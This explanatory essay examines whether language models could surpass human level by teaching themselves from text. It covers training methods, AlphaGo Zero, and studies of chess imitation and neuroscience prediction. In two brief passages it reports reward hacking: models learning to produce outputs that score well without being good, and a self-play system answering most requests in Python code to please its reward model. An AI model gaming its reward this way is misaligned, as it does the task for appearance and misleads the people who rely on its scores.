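# Can language models surpass human level by teaching themselves from text instead of human annotations?

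## How language models learn from text and from human annotation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from a very large body of text and then from answers and judgements that people produce to train them. Some researchers argue that relying on these answers and judgements limits a model to human level, and that a model that taught itself from text could go further.

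Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Could Autonomously Learn Without External Supervision* that super-human models "cannot rely solely on human annotations" and would also have to learn by themselves. In their method, Autonomous Learning, a model questions itself about books. Human-annotated data consists of answers, demonstrations and preference judgements that people produce for training. Unannotated text consists of books, web pages and papers written for other purposes, with no training labels added. People wrote most of that text too, so a method can drop the annotations and still depend heavily on human work.

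### Pretraining: predicting the next token

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. Ji and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PT}} = -\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1}; \theta)$$

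where $d$ is a document in the corpus $\mathcal{D}$, $u_i$ is its $i$-th token and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 after the first five words incurs a loss of 0.22 on that token, and a model that gives it 0.01 incurs a loss of 4.6. Nobody had to mark "Paris" as correct, because the next word of the text is itself the target.

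A model's log-perplexity is the average of this loss on text it has not seen, and lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. OpenAI's chief scientist gives it more weight, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that prediction has already produced.

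Language models are trained on very large amounts of text, and people no longer write all of it. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team's data pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, meaning text written by other models.

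This stage produces a base model, which continues text well but is an unreliable assistant, since the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. The model has also learned from writers of very uneven ability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model must learn the misconception to predict text well, but no developer wants it to assert the misconception in half of its replies. The later stages select from what the base model can already produce and also add to it, though how much they add is disputed.

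### Supervised fine-tuning: imitating answers

In supervised fine-tuning the developer trains the model further on questions paired with the answers it should give. The loss has the same form as before, except that it counts only the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{(q,a)} \log P(a \mid q; \theta)$$

The only way to lower the training loss is to make the supplied answer $a$ more probable after the question $q$. The model therefore learns to imitate whoever wrote $a$, including that writer's mistakes. Ji and colleagues use $E$ to denote the external source of these question-answer pairs, which can be a person or another language model.

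*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, wrote demonstrations of good replies to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. Some came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors made up others because customers were not yet sending the older models many instructions.

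### Learning from preferences

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Ouyang and colleagues relied on this difference in their next two steps. First, contractors ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Then they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, the reward model gives each one a score (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This last step used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The contractors no longer took part, but every score was an estimate of what they would have preferred.

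A small amount of human annotation had a large effect. Evaluators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had only been pretrained.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. They then show that, for a model trained to maximise reward without straying far from a reference model, the reward can be written in terms of the model's own probabilities:

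$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the trained model back. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the question alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same question. What remains is a loss that needs only pairs of answers. Divide the probability that the trained model gives an answer $y$ by the probability that the reference gives it, and call the logarithm of that ratio $h_\theta(y)$. The loss is then

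$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. At the start, the trained model and the reference are identical, so the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

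Two features of the formula matter for methods without annotators. First, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Second, the formula doesn't require a person to have chosen $y_w$. A researcher can fill both slots with the model's own answers, ranked by some rule, and training will run just as smoothly if the ranking is wrong.

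### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

For some tasks no one's preference is needed. A program can compare the result of a sum with the known result, or run a piece of code against tests. A reward that a rule, a program or a proof checker computes in this way is a checkable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on them, with an objective that keeps the structure of preference training and puts a verification function $v$ where the reward model used to be:

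$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, v(x,y) - \beta\, \text{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right] \right]$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took this furthest at the time with a model named R1-Zero. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts. A rule scored each attempt for a correct final result and for following the required format, and left the reasoning in between unconstrained. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

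$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If only correctness counts and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every attempt scores the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves sometimes but not always.

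R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in large-scale training, the model being trained learns to produce outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking.

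Most requests are open-ended and have no answer key, however. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer practice in which a language model grades each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The grades are then combined into one reward. This extends reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, but the result depends on the quality of the grader.

Developers now mix these methods and do not always follow the classical order. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and only then fine-tuned it on demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that paid human workers still help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

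### Four human contributions

Across these stages, people supply the text, the questions, the answers, and the judgement of quality. A method may remove each of these separately. InstructGPT and R1-Zero differ on three of the four.

| Human contribution | InstructGPT | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The pretraining corpus of GPT-3 | The pretraining corpus of DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Questions | Prompts from customers and contractors | Set problems in mathematics, coding and logic |
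| Answers | Contractors' full demonstrations | No worked solutions; known final answers and test cases remain |
| Judgement of quality | Contractors' rankings, which a reward model then imitates | A rule that checks against the answer key or the tests |

Unlike InstructGPT, R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to copy. Its training still used known answers, but a program checked the model's work against them instead of the model learning to imitate them. It would be wrong to describe R1-Zero as trained "without human data", because the text, the questions and the final answers all came from people.

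Methods described as needing no annotation still depend on human work. The base model was trained on text by millions of writers, including textbooks with exercises and solutions, and some of that text serves much the same purpose as annotation. People also choose the problems or documents used in the method, and that choice determines what the model can learn.

Human judgement can also enter training indirectly. To make the finished R1 model more helpful, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs of responses and had an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, decide which response in each pair was better. It asked four times per pair, shuffled the order to cancel any bias towards the first answer, and discarded pairs with no clear winner. No contractors ranked the responses, but DeepSeek-V3's developers had already tuned it to suit human preferences. When a model grades against a rubric, people contribute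 only a page of instructions, but those instructions still determine what counts as good.

Human input does not necessarily limit a model to human level. An answer key can be used to check a model's result without showing how to reach it, and the model may find a better method than the person who compiled the key. Whether a particular input limits the outcome must be determined case by case.

### Three meanings of "beyond human level"

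"Surpassing human level" can mean that a model does better than the people who supplied its data. InstructGPT would meet this standard if its replies were better than those its 40 contractors could write. This is the weakest sense of the phrase and the most relevant to whether annotation is a limit, because it compares the model with the people it learned from.

In a stronger sense, surpassing human level means outperforming the best experts on a task. The contractors may have been ordinary writers, so beating them would be little evidence that the model can outperform novelists or lawyers. Testing the stronger claim requires leading experts to attempt the same task under comparable conditions.

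The third sense is producing knowledge that nobody had, such as a proof of an open conjecture. An exam with an answer key cannot demonstrate this, because somebody already knows the answers. Expert-level skill does not guarantee new knowledge, and a system can produce new knowledge without expert-level skill across a whole field. For example, a program that searches through millions of candidates might find a new formula and still be worse than a good mathematician at most of mathematics.

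R1-Zero's score of 86.7% is well above the average of the people who sat the same competition, and DeepSeek-AI reports that the model surpassed them. The score is evidence of a strong method, but it leaves open whether a model can surpass the people who supplied its training data, because the contestants had not supplied it. It also leaves open whether a model can surpass the best people in the field, since the comparison is with the average contestant, and whether it can solve problems no one has solved, since these had known solutions.

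## The argument that human annotation limits a model to human level

The case for learning from text instead of from annotations has four premises:

1. A model that imitates annotators stays near their level.
2. Annotators cannot reliably judge work that is better than their own.
3. Expert annotation is scarce.
4. A model's own understanding of a text may come to exceed an annotator's.

Premises 1 and 2 describe a limit on how capable a model can become from human annotation, and premise 3 describes a shortage of that annotation. Even if all three are true, learning from text might work no better than learning from annotation, so the argument also needs premise 4.

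### Who holds which premise

Ji and colleagues hold premise 1 in a loose form. They write that the quality of human-annotated data "has its limitations" as models move from weak to strong. The mathematics of supervised fine-tuning gives a sharper version. Let $Q$ be the distribution of the annotators' answers and $P$ the model's. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state the standard result:

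$$\arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q}\left[-\log P(X)\right] = Q$$

The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the annotators exactly, so improving on their answers raises it. Suppose annotators answer a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93. Training would therefore lower the second model's probability for the right answer toward 70%.

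The premise includes the word "near" because a model can do better than its typical annotator. If the annotators make their mistakes on different questions, the right answer to each question is still the most probable one, and a user can always take the most probable answer. Some chess models outplay the people whose games they learned from.

The clearest source for premise 2 is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", where an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a similar limit on its own method, in which a model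 writes the questions it trains on. According to the paper, where no checkable reward exists, the best achievable performance depends on how well the reward model judges.

This ceiling is higher than the one in premise 1. A mathematician, for example, can check every line of a proof she would never have found. Premise 2 is most plausible when the quality of the work becomes clear only later, as with a treatment plan, or when the work is too long for anyone to check.

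Several authors hold premise 3, but they differ on what is scarce. Ji and colleagues point to the cost of annotation for supervised fine-tuning. Kuba and colleagues point to the limited number and difficulty of the prompts people write, which limit what reinforcement learning can teach even when scoring is automatic. Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data that could still improve a strong system. However, a shortage is not a fixed limit, since a developer with more money can hire more experts. Scarcity could explain why a model stalls below expert level, but not why a model would be unable to surpass it.

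Premise 4 comes from Ji and colleagues and has the least support. They write that as models advance to super-human capabilities, a model's "self-derived understanding could surpass that of human-generated content". This assumes super-human capability, so it cannot be a reason to expect it. A less circular argument is that an annotator who writes questions about a medical paper has limited time and may know little outside one speciality, whereas the model has read much of the surrounding literature and might connect the paper to it. Only experiments can settle whether this produces better training material.

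### The precedent of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, is the best-known system to improve by giving up human examples. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, learned first from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) gives reasons for this that resemble premises 1 and 3: expert data is often "expensive, unreliable, or simply unavailable", and it may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it.

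AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. Before each move in training, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network, and counts how often it tries each move. These counts give a second set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually much stronger than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner, $z$, as +1 or −1. Training then reduces

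$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves the first guess towards the search's output. The third keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets to learn from.

The program began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, under the conditions of the original match. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

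A control experiment bears more directly on premise 1. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations.

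AlphaGo Master also began by learning from human games, then went through the same kind of self-play as AlphaGo Zero, and it was already much stronger than any human player. The Go results therefore support the claim that imitation alone limits a system to human level, but they give little reason to think that human data limits what the system learns afterwards.

### Why text differs from Go

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules first among the things they built in. The program used the rules to work out the position after any series of moves and to score every finished game. The researchers had to choose a suitable scoring system, because the usual human ones are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. Each of the millions of training games then had a correct result that no person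 needed to supply.

When a model reads a history of the French Revolution and writes an answer about its causes, no rule determines whether the answer is right in the way that the rules of Go determine who won a game. The model can compare its answer with the text, but the text may be wrong or may not cover the point, and the comparison itself takes judgement. The model also can't use the book to try out alternatives and see what follows, as a Go program can with moves, because the book contains only what its author chose to include.

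The search has no obvious counterpart either. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. The search thus produced better moves than the network could by itself. In Ji and colleagues' method, the document has this role, because the model learns to match from memory the answers it gives when it can see the document. But the search grew stronger as the network did, while a document stays the same. Progress would stop once the model could recall everything it had got from the document, unless a stronger model also gets more out of the same document, as premise 4 assumes.

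When the score is only an estimate, self-play can go wrong. Kuba and colleagues found that, with one reward model, their system learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that self-play as researchers had practised it was "too narrow" and good mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go than most subjects are, because they allow checkable rewards, so the Go precedent applies to them much better than to history or medicine.

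### The objection that text is human too

People also wrote the books that models train on, and pretraining minimises the same kind of loss as supervised fine-tuning. If imitating annotators limits a model to the annotators' level, then predicting text should limit it to the writers' level. A developer who gave up annotation would replace a few dozen contractors with millions of authors, some of them leading experts, so the limit would be higher but still human.

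The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that human ability may not be enough to predict text that people wrote. He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next, which is harder. Similarly, the researchers behind a scientific paper learned the result by running the experiment, while a perfect predictor would have to predict it before reading it. The argument also applies to human error, since an actress who could foresee exactly which mistakes someone will make, and then perform them, need not be prone to those mistakes herself.

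Finzi and colleagues tested a small version of this idea. They generated sequences of 512 symbols in which the chance of each symbol depended only on the one before it. The program that wrote a sequence had the full table of these chances, but the language models saw only part of it. To predict well, the models had to estimate the missing chances from the sequence so far. They learned to do this, although the generating program had no such ability, and their loss fell to the theoretical level for a predictor that uses both the visible part of the table and these estimates.

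The computation needed to learn such an ability depends on how hard it is to work backwards from the data. In a companion experiment, the researchers used a process that is difficult to reverse, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Yudkowsky's prime number example is also difficult to reverse, and the post concedes that GPT models will not learn to factor large numbers.

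Sutskever has made a similar case. In a recorded talk, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he described accurate prediction as the way to "operationalize understanding". In a March 2023 interview, Patel asked him whether prediction could do no more than match human performance. Sutskever answered that a good enough predictor has learned what makes people think and act as they do, so one could ask it what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

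These arguments establish that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post accepted this but objected to parts of the reasoning, because we cannot infer from a task's difficulty how well a particular network will do at it. A model may also infer more than it shows in its writing. A perfect predictor of a careless student produces a careless essay, so any superhuman ability would need something further to bring it out, such as Sutskever's imagined expert or reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and that pretraining data is finite. His doubt concerns what prediction had achieved in practice, so it does not refute the argument about what prediction could achieve in principle.

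### The objection that progress requires action in the world

Silver and Sutton agree that human annotation is a limit, but they think the lasting source of improvement is experience rather than reading. By experience they mean data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. They argue that this data gets better as the system does, whereas any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data will soon fall behind. They also think the reward should come from the consequences of the system's actions. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports on the taste gives better feedback than an expert who judges the recipe beforehand.

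Their historical example is their strongest challenge to premise 4. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and testing them against the world. A system that cannot do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however sophisticated it is. By this reasoning, a model could understand its books better than any annotator and still share all the books' mistakes.

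Text does record some observations and experimental results, though. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already recorded, and language models have predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments better than neuroscientists did. A reader who notices that published measurements contradict a published theory has evidence against the theory without running an experiment. But the reader cannot choose the next measurement, so Silver and Sutton's objection is strongest for questions on which nobody has yet collected the relevant data.

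Silver and Sutton's idea of experience also extends beyond the physical world. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a proof checker counts as an environment, the disagreement with Ji and colleagues is about whether a document can correct a model as a proof checker can. Kuba and colleagues partly agree with Silver and Sutton. They expect human knowledge of the physical world to limit their method until AI systems can collect their own observations.

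### The objection that self-teaching adds no information

A model that writes its own questions and answers has only its parameters and its documents to draw on. It can rearrange what is there, but where would anything new come from? Information theory makes the point precisely. Let $W$ be some fact of interest, $X$ everything the model has read, and $Y$ whatever it then writes. The data processing inequality states that

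$$I(Y; W) \le I(X; W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No processing of $X$ can make $Y$ more informative about $W$ than $X$ already was. Random sampling of the model's outputs doesn't help, because the randomness has no connection with $W$.

Finzi and colleagues accept the inequality but deny that it determines what a model can learn, because it doesn't account for the computation that learning requires. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the best move in every chess position from the rules alone, but real learners can't. AlphaZero, a later program that learned both chess and Go by self-play, began with a short statement of the rules and ended with superhuman skill and megabytes of learned parameters, yet by the classical measures it gained almost no information.

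Their alternative measure depends on how much computation the learner has. Among all the programs $P$ that can run within a time limit $T$, one finds the program $P^*$ that gives the shortest total description of the data:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the program. The length of $P^*$ is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can extract. The rest looks random to that learner. Unlike the classical quantities, epiplexity can increase just by processing existing data on a computer.

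The researchers showed this with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A simple rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours, and the language models had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models learned the pattern almost at once, but it contained little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained and learned a large amount of structure. All three rules are equally short to write down, so computation can create noise as easily as learnable structure.

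A model that studies documents can be useful by drawing conclusions that the text implies but nobody has drawn. Two papers from separate fields may together imply a result that neither contains. Working out that result adds no information by the classical measure, but it may be very valuable to a reader. The objection still holds when the text lacks the relevant information. If nothing in the text bears on the melting point of a new compound, no amount of thought will supply it. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a given task. The measure also does not distinguish valid inferences from mistaken ones, and models that train repeatedly on their own unchecked output can become less accurate.

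### What would count for or against each premise

Experiments could contradict each premise. The fairest test of premise 4 would give two copies of one model the same text. One copy would learn from questions and answers it wrote itself, and the other from an equal number written by experts. Both copies would then take an exam with an answer key that neither the model nor those experts had written.

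| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation keeps a model near the annotators' level | Models that learn only from one group's answers level off at that group's score, and better annotators raise the score | Such models clearly beat the best member of the group on new questions |
| 2. Annotators cannot judge work better than their own | Raters often choose the worse answer when a later outcome or a formal proof shows which was better | Raters reliably choose the better answer on tasks they could not do themselves |
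| 3. Expert annotation is scarce | Each new batch of expert answers still improves the model when the money or the experts run out | Gains stop while experts are still available, or a small set of answers achieves nearly all of them |
| 4. A model's understanding may exceed an annotator's | The copy that wrote its own material does better in the final exam | The copy that learned from experts does as well or better, including when the starting model is much stronger |

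## Models that outperform the people whose text they learned from

A model that learned only by imitation and still beat the best person it had imitated would count against premise 1. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) produced such models in chess, where people and programs share a rating scale. A second experiment, BrainBench, compared how well models and neuroscientists predicted the results of real studies.

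### Chess learned from weak players

Zhang and colleagues trained three versions of a network they called ChessFormer on games from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its users' games. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one version, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6", and the networks learned to predict the next character. The researchers did not show the networks the board, give them the rules or reward them for winning.

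The researchers rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three levels of difficulty. The network with the cap of 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one with the cap of 1300 reached about 1500. Both therefore played better than everyone whose games they learned from. The network with the cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

These results depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a program favours the moves its network considers most likely. If the network gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, the program plays it with probability

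$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the network gives a good move 40% and two blunders 30% each. At a temperature of 1 the program plays the good move 40% of the time, as the human players would. At 0.5 it plays the good move 47% of the time, and at 0.1 it does so 90% of the time. The ratings above come from a temperature of 0.001, at which the program almost always plays the likeliest move. At a temperature of 1, none of the networks exceeded its cap.

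### Why a vote can beat every voter

Zhang and colleagues proved that an imitator cannot beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1, provided that every teacher is equally likely to answer every question. A perfect imitator $\hat f$ of $k$ teachers gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the teachers give it. Its expected score $R$ is then the average of their scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

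A low temperature turns this average into a vote. If three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (all three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time). With five such advisers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. But if the advisers all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time no matter how many vote.

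ChessFormer is not told who played which game. Its probabilities reflect how often players chose each move in similar positions, and at a low temperature it picks the most popular one. Weak players may play sensibly for most of a game and then give away a piece, but if they blunder in different positions, the most popular move is usually not a blunder. The researchers checked this by estimating, at each move, how much the low temperature improved the chance of winning. The gain averaged about two percentage points, but it came largely from a few positions where it was much larger.

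Voting helps only if the voters disagree, which may explain why the third network failed. In positions that came up often, the players' moves became less varied as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not explained this way. Players rated 1500 may not know some of what stronger players know, and voting among them cannot add that knowledge.

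All the networks finished near 1500, and this limit seems to come from the games that ChessFormer learned from rather than the size of the network. In *CHSM8* (2026), a newer chess model, also trained only by prediction, played 200 games against each of several older ones. It beat the ChessFormer with the 1500 cap by a margin worth 363 Elo points, but its margin over Chess-GPT, which is the same size as ChessFormer and reads games in the same format, was only 166.

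ChessFormer outperformed the people who supplied its data, which is the weakest sense of "beyond human level". It was far weaker than the best players, since even Stockfish's easiest level, rated about 1550, was rated higher. Zhang and colleagues also state that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Drawing on specialists and combining what they know

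A model can also outperform the people it imitates by learning whom to follow on each subject, or by combining facts that different people know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call these "skill selection" and "skill generalization", and they call the averaging out of errors "skill denoising". They tested all three in an invented world of people, places and occupations, so that earlier training could not help the models. They trained language models on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones.

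In the test of denoising, each expert knew only 20% of the facts, but a model that learned from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Choosing the most common answer works even though each expert is usually wrong, because the experts' correct answers all match while their wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. On yes-or-no questions, the wrong answers would also match each other, and they would outnumber the correct ones.

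Real experts often share misconceptions about subjects outside their own. Selection can still work if people write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. The condition requires that, on the whole, experts who know more about a question write more of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer has the reverse scores. On a test split evenly between the two subjects, each scores 60%. If each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an imitator scores 78% even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues'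 proof does not rule this out, because it assumes everyone writes equally about everything.

In the experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to their own subjects. This is probably how chatbots came to know more subjects than any person does.

Generalisation proved harder. The researchers asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required facts from two different experts. For example, the model might be asked where a book's author was born when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows that writer's birthplace. The model knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies based on which words occur together. Rewording the training paragraphs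 in several ways raised this to 37%. Accuracy passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, which reduces the problem to recalling two facts, each known to some expert.

Such answers are a small-scale version of knowledge that nobody had, although the researchers had all the facts and could mark the answers. They support the idea that a model can draw conclusions its sources only imply, but they also show that it may do so unreliably. The taxonomy leaves out what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery", so it does not explain how an imitator could acquire an ability that none of its sources have.

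### BrainBench and the prediction of neuroscience results

Chess games and invented facts are much simpler than scientific literature. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2024) tested whether models trained on scientific papers could predict the results of new ones.

For BrainBench, neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, changing the result but not the background or methods. For example, they turned "decreases" into "increases" or swapped the roles of two brain regions. People taking the test clicked on the abstract they thought was real. For a language model, the researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which is lower for text the model predicts better, and counted the version with the lower perplexity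 as the model's choice.

The 15 models averaged 81.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists, who had ten years' experience in the field on average, scored 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score only to 66.2%. The models dated from 2022 and 2023, and some had only seven billion parameters. Base models scored a few percentage points higher than their chat-tuned versions, so people's demonstrations and preferences cannot explain the result.

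A model could also score well by having read the real abstracts during training. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for text that the model predicts easily but an ordinary compression program compresses poorly. The Gettysburg Address fit this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. This check is weak for scientific papers, because papers known to be in a model's training data gave much the same results as papers known to be absent. Two other findings are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier ones were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. A small model that the team trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items, also beat the human experts.

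The models used the rest of the abstract and did not just spot something unnatural in the rewritten sentences. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers showed them only those sentences, without the background and methods. But they may not have read the abstract as a scientist would. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. Picking the right result is therefore poor evidence for the kind of understanding that premise 4 attributes to models.

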